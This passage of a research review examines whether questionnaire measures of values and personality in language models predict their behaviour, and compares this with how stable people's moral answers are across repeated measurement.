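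The requests came from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real queries with five possible replies each. For the dataset, 681 people rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. For example, a reply counts as expressing benevolence if people who scored higher on benevolence tended to identify with it.

For each reply r to a query s, the researchers calculated the probability P(r | s) that the model would produce it. They then scored each value or trait c as

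score(c) = average over queries of [average of log P(r | s) over the replies that express c]

This gave them a second ranking of the values and traits for each model, which they compared with the questionnaire ranking. The table shows the average rank correlation across the eight models.

| Comparison | Values | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Longer and shorter questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
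| Longer questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Shorter questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Part of this gap could come from how Song and colleagues scored the replies. A long reply has a lower total probability than a short one, so a value that happens to appear in long replies would rank low for every model. The gap remained when they used the average probability per token, but some topics are harder to predict word by word, and the score doesn't subtract how predictable the replies to each query are in general.

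Their persona test avoids most of this problem because it compares the same replies with and without a persona. The researchers told seven of the models to play people of a given gender, age group, political orientation or level of education. They compared the shifts in the models' values with real differences between such groups in the European Social Survey, using a similarity measure that runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The average was 0.60 for the longer values questionnaire and −0.03 for the reply probabilities. A right-wing persona scored 0.70 on the questionnaire and −0.69 on the replies.

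If the same gap exists in the moral benchmark, a model with a high susceptibility index S may not change its advice to the same degree when it plays different characters. However, the benchmark's personas are more detailed than a demographic label and could affect a model's replies more consistently.

Song and colleagues also found that models probably answer related questionnaire items consistently because the wording makes it obvious what each item measures. They rewrote the items to make this less obvious, for example by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going. On the longer personality questionnaire, the share of variation in a model's ratings that the traits explained fell from 49% to 24%. On the values questionnaire it fell from 53% to 43%, a drop that could be due to chance.

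### Letters, housing and advice

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, had models carry out tasks. They gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations, and then asked the models to:

- write reference letters for men and women
- recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users
- advise people facing moral dilemmas

The models' questionnaire scores were related to one another much as theory predicts. For example, sexism and racism scores had a correlation of 0.47. But models that scored lower on sexism or racism tended to show more of the corresponding bias in the tasks. Purity/Sanctity scores were at best weakly related to the models' advice. Jung and colleagues suggest that openly sexist or racist statements trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

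The tasks are imperfect measures too. The researchers measured sexism in the letters by counting stereotypical words, and their list of words associated with women includes the pronouns "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about a woman can therefore score as more stereotypical just because it refers to her by pronoun. In one of the purity dilemmas, advice to confront a friend about her body odour counted as upholding purity, which is quite different from the questionnaire's item on chastity. The housing task has neither problem, because it compares characteristics such as income, rent and unemployment in the neighbourhoods that a model recommends to each group.

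### Ratings, choices and written answers

In *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses shown in both orders, and wrote its own answer, all for the same 5,144 situations. The study covers 35 configurations, each a model with a fixed prompt format and settings. About half of them gave too few usable answers to compare their ratings with their choices.

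In all 17 configurations with enough data, the models chose the response they had rated higher more often than chance. The median rate was about 73%, with tied ratings counted as half. Ten of the 17 also met the study's requirements for statistical significance, enough valid answers, and consistent results across four sets of situations. A model that gave every response the same rating would score 50% on this test, however repeatable its ratings were.

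Ratings agreed less with written answers than with choices. The researchers ranked the ten Schwartz values according to each kind of answer, and the median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices but 0.43 between ratings and written answers. It was 0.04 between a standard values questionnaire and the written answers. The software that identified values in the written answers may partly explain these low correlations, because different programs often disagreed about the same text. None of the configurations had enough usable value labels to meet the study's own standard for this comparison.

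A model's ratings can differ widely from its choices and from what it writes itself. In one case, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but it chose a different response in all eight comparisons that included the top-rated one. When it wrote its own answer, it focused on legal options and safety.

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2026) reports a similar problem within written answers. In five small open models, the value preferences inferred from short answers correlated only weakly with those inferred from long ones.

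### Choices that contradict each other

A model's choices can also conflict with one another. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with "value ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome in order of desirability. One ladder starts with a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes and ends with the person happier than ever before. A model that prefers ordinary happiness to some other outcome should also prefer intense happiness to that outcome.

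The researchers compared each version on 100 ladders with 30 fixed alternatives, ten times in each order, at a temperature of zero. A model passed if its preference for the ladder never fell as the outcome improved.

*Incoherent Values?*, a presentation of the results by the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, reports that models correctly ordered two versions from the same ladder 97.3% of the time. They passed only 59.5% of the time against the fixed alternatives. When the alternative was saving one alligator, GLM-4.5 Hybrid became less likely to choose human happiness at two of the six steps that increased the happiness. Letting GPT-5.4 reason first raised its pass rate from 41% to 59%.

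A model can also pass this test without having any preference. If it always chose the option labelled A, it would choose the ladder half the time at every step and pass every comparison. Random variation can also make a model fail when its underlying preference shifts as expected. If its probability of choosing the ladder rose steadily from 20% to 80%, twenty independent choices per version would still show a false drop at about a fifth of the steps. A temperature of zero removes most of this variation, and the researchers also measured the overall trend.

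### Would a smaller spread improve prediction?

None of the four main studies above relates the spread of repeated ratings to behaviour. Jung and colleagues averaged five runs, and Song and colleagues averaged ratings over two versions of the answer scale. Chetvergov and colleagues took one sample at temperature zero. Ajayi and colleagues used choices rather than ratings and combined repeated choices into a single percentage.

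We can still estimate how much a smaller spread could help. Random variation in ratings weakens their correlation with behaviour. If we measure the behaviour without error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that isn't random. On the assumptions used earlier, about 83% of the variance in DeepSeek V3's ratings lies between personas, and 99.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The square roots are 0.91 and 0.998. If DeepSeek's ratings correlated with behaviour at 0.30, making them as repeatable as Claude's would raise the correlation only to about 0.33. Random variation in the ratings is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that questionnaires predict behaviour poorly.

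The spread of repeated ratings might still help to predict which answers are unreliable. To test this, researchers could pair each questionnaire item with a practical dilemma and ask for both a rating and advice ten times. If the advice also varied more for items whose ratings varied more, that would be evidence that the spread is related to behaviour. Comparing items within one model would avoid differences in software and temperature between companies.

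### How often people change their moral answers

People change their answers to moral questions too. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, six questions appeared twice in every session. The researchers varied the order of the patients and their characteristics to make the repeats harder to recognise.

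For each repeated question, stability was the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. It averaged at least 99% on three questions where nearly everyone agreed, but 86% to 88% on three that divided people. Of the 52 participants, 47 changed their answer to a repeated question at least once.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. On one of the divisive questions, people averaged 13.7 seconds when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to characteristics such as waiting time and years of life gained. People's choices were less stable when these weights made the two patients nearly equal, much as a model's replies split when two ratings have similar logits.

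The least repeatable model in the moral benchmark may give its usual rating more than nine times out of ten, at least as often as people stuck to their usual choice on the divisive kidney questions. These percentages don't show whether the model or the people were steadier, because the people were choosing between two options in deliberately difficult cases, while the model was rating ordinary statements at a temperature of 0.1.

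People's scores on the moral questionnaire also change somewhat when they retake it. Graham and colleagues gave it to a group of students twice, about five weeks apart, and the foundation scores from the two sittings correlated at roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

Unlike a model in a fresh conversation, people may remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which makes their views look more stable. They may also change their minds between sittings, which lowers the correlation between their earlier and later answers even if the questionnaire works perfectly. A model's repeated ratings are independent samples from the same fixed distribution, so a thousand more would estimate that distribution more precisely but could not show whether a value lasts.

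To get closer to a human retest, researchers have to change something between the two measurements. Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard* uses simulated conversations on different topics in place of two points in time. It checks whether a character who values tradition more than another character in one conversation still does in the next.

### No attitude, or a poor question?

Survey researchers have long disagreed about what unstable answers mean. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many had changed sides, but answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart, which is hard to explain if people were gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that many respondents had no real attitude on some issues and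 answered more or less at random, while others had fixed opinions.

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Christopher Achen argued that people do have underlying positions, and that their answers vary around those positions mostly because survey questions are vague. When he corrected for this measurement error, people's positions appeared much more stable.

Converse's and Achen's explanations can both fit the same data. Suppose answers to a yes/no question correlate at 0.4 between any two interviews. On Converse's account, 40% of people could have fixed opinions while the other 60% answer as if by coin toss each time. On Achen's account, everyone could have a lasting position, but their answers would also include random error with 1.5 times the variance of those positions. Two or three interviews per person are rarely enough to tell these possibilities apart.

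In a rough test using the kidney study, a range from firm to weak preferences fits the data better than a division into people with fixed preferences and people with none. The study has up to twenty answers per person to each repeated question. If two-thirds of participants had fixed preferences and the rest chose at random, average stability would be about 87%, as it was on the divisive questions, but people's stability scores would have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was about 14. A range of preferences is closer to Achen's view, although the variation in people's answers seems to come more from close decisions than from vague questions.

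The two accounts also imply different ratings for a model with a low R, such as DeepSeek V3. If Converse's explanation applies, the model has no position in some cells. Its ratings there should range widely and depend little on the persona, and their average would not reflect its values. If Achen's applies, the model has a position that the item or scale captures poorly, perhaps because the position lies between two whole numbers. Its ratings should fall close together, their average should reflect that position, and a clearer question should reduce the spread.

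DeepSeek's ratings vary more than twice as much between personas as between repetitions, so DeepSeek isn't answering at random in most cells. The model could still have no position in a minority of them.

Converse's reasoning is less useful for models than for people when R is high. A person without an opinion has little reason to give the same answer two years later, so stable answers are some evidence of a real attitude. That reasoning fails for a model like the one that nearly always chose 17 when asked for a random number.

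Achen's approach separates a person's position from errors that vary independently between interviews. Applied to a language model, it would include a constant response bias or wording effect in the model's position. Under either account, a high R does not establish that the model has the value in question.

### Separating a rater's views from scale use

One way to look for stable views is to remove each rater's general use of the scale and see what remains. *Too Categorical to be Human*, a study of how people and language models rate emotional situations, applies this test to 41 people. Each person rated up to 30 imagined situations on 17 questions, such as how pleasant or fair the situation was.

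The researchers calculated how each person's ratings differed from those of other people who rated the same situations. They then split each person's situations into two random halves and averaged the differences on each question within each half. The two resulting profiles correlated at 0.66 on average. The correlation was still 0.66 after the researchers removed each person's average rating, and 0.69 after they also removed the person's spread. People therefore differed in consistent ways that the average and spread of their ratings could not explain. Both halves came from the same session, so the result doesn't show that these differences last over time.

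The same method would work on the moral benchmark, with models as the raters, personas in place of situations, and questionnaire items in place of the 17 questions. Researchers would rescale the ratings so that every model has the same average and spread. They would then subtract the other models' average for each persona and item, and compare the remaining differences in one half of the personas with those in the other half.

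Researchers have to rescale the ratings before calculating how a model differs from the others. Suppose the other models average 4, 4 and 2 on three items for every persona, while one model moves each rating halfway toward 3 and gives 3.5, 3.5 and 2.5. Its differences from the others are −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5 in both halves, so the halves correlate perfectly, but only because the model uses less of the scale. Rescaling first removes these differences.

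A model might also use the relevance scale differently from the agreement scale, so researchers should rescale the two types of item separately. Any pattern that remained would be better evidence of a distinctive moral outlook than a high R, because it would have to recur across different personas. The pattern could still reflect how a model reacts to the wording of individual items, since both halves would contain the same thirty items.
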